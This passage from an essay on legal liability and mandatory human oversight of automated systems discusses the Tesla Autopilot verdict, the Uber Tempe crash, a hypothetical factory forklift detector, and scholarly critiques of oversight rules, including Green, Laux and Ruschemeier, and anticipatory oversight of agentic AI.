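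The jury's division of fault fits the experiments in which people mostly blamed the human driver when a person and a machine both failed. But blaming the human does not necessarily spare the vendor a large payment. Tesla, with a third of the fault, owes far more than McGee's share of the compensation, about $86 million.

The same division could have a different effect in a factory. Suppose a jury sets a worker's damages at $1 million and finds the vendor one-third at fault and the employer two-thirds. The worker cannot sue the employer. In states where each defendant pays only its own share and the jury may assign a share to the employer, the vendor pays about $330,000. In states that ignore the employer's share, the vendor could have to pay the whole million. Under the new EU directive, a vendor whose product was defective would also owe the worker the full amount, and could then seek a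 contribution from others only if national law allowed it.

Criminal law can be harder on the person at the controls. In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez had to watch an automated system and step in, which is closer to a reviewer's job than McGee's situation was. A reviewer who made an honest mistake in four seconds would be much less likely to face charges than one who had stopped watching.

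### The dispute over mandatory human oversight

Supporters of mandatory oversight argue that a person must be able to stop a faulty system and explain what happened. Software can do neither in a way the law recognises, so without a named person each company involved can blame another. A reviewer may also notice problems the designers did not anticipate.

Ben Green disputes much of this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally cannot perform the oversight that the policies require, so the policies create a false sense of security, make it easier to adopt flawed software, and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show beforehand that the proposed oversight works, and would let the public review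 the agency's case.

Green wrote about government decisions, such as those on welfare or bail, where a person often has minutes or days to think. The argument about human ability applies even more strongly to a forklift reviewer who has four seconds to decide. Accountability is a weaker objection here, because the employer remains responsible under workplace law whether or not it appoints a reviewer. The vendor benefits more than the employer from having a reviewer, at least in countries where a vendor's liability is reduced by another party's share of the fault.

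Tesla's marketing illustrates Green's concern. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 promotional film, later found to be staged, in which Tesla claimed that the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons". If a factory keeps a reviewer only for legal reasons, the reviewer causes delay and gives the factory someone to name in the accident report, but adds very little safety.

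Chiodo and colleagues likewise warn against making a human the scapegoat, and find that UK and EU law focuses on forms of oversight that may not achieve their purpose. They want the law to distinguish between forms of human involvement when it assigns responsibility. In the factory, the law would then distinguish a supervisor who can patrol, stop trucks and change the software's settings from one who can only press "confirm".

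In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier examine a narrower weakness in the law. Article 14 expects makers to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, but employers control many of its causes, such as workload and time pressure. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that a duty to make people aware of something would be easy to enforce. They propose that technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI.

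Article 14 also mentions only excessive trust, but reviewers can trust a detector too little, as the baggage screeners did. A reviewer trained only to be sceptical of the software might dismiss even more true alerts. A better standard would require employers to measure both kinds of error with test alerts and to change the arrangement if the reviewer makes the results worse.

It may be possible to keep someone answerable without live review. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) discuss AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. They propose that the person in charge should set the rules in advance, decide when the system must ask for help, and inspect the results afterwards. That person would have to explain any harm, even if they weren't at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. This moral duty falls short of blame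 and doesn't by itself create legal liability.

In the factory, the proposal would place responsibility on the plant manager more than on the reviewer. The manager decides which hazards the software looks for, whether its warnings go directly to the drivers and who reads the log, and has weeks to make these decisions. An investigator could then ask whether the manager chose the wrong rule, the installer set it up incorrectly, the software failed to follow it, or nobody checked the results. The manager could still become a scapegoat if head office refused to pay for barriers, so the company would have to give the manager a budget and the authority to stop the trucks.
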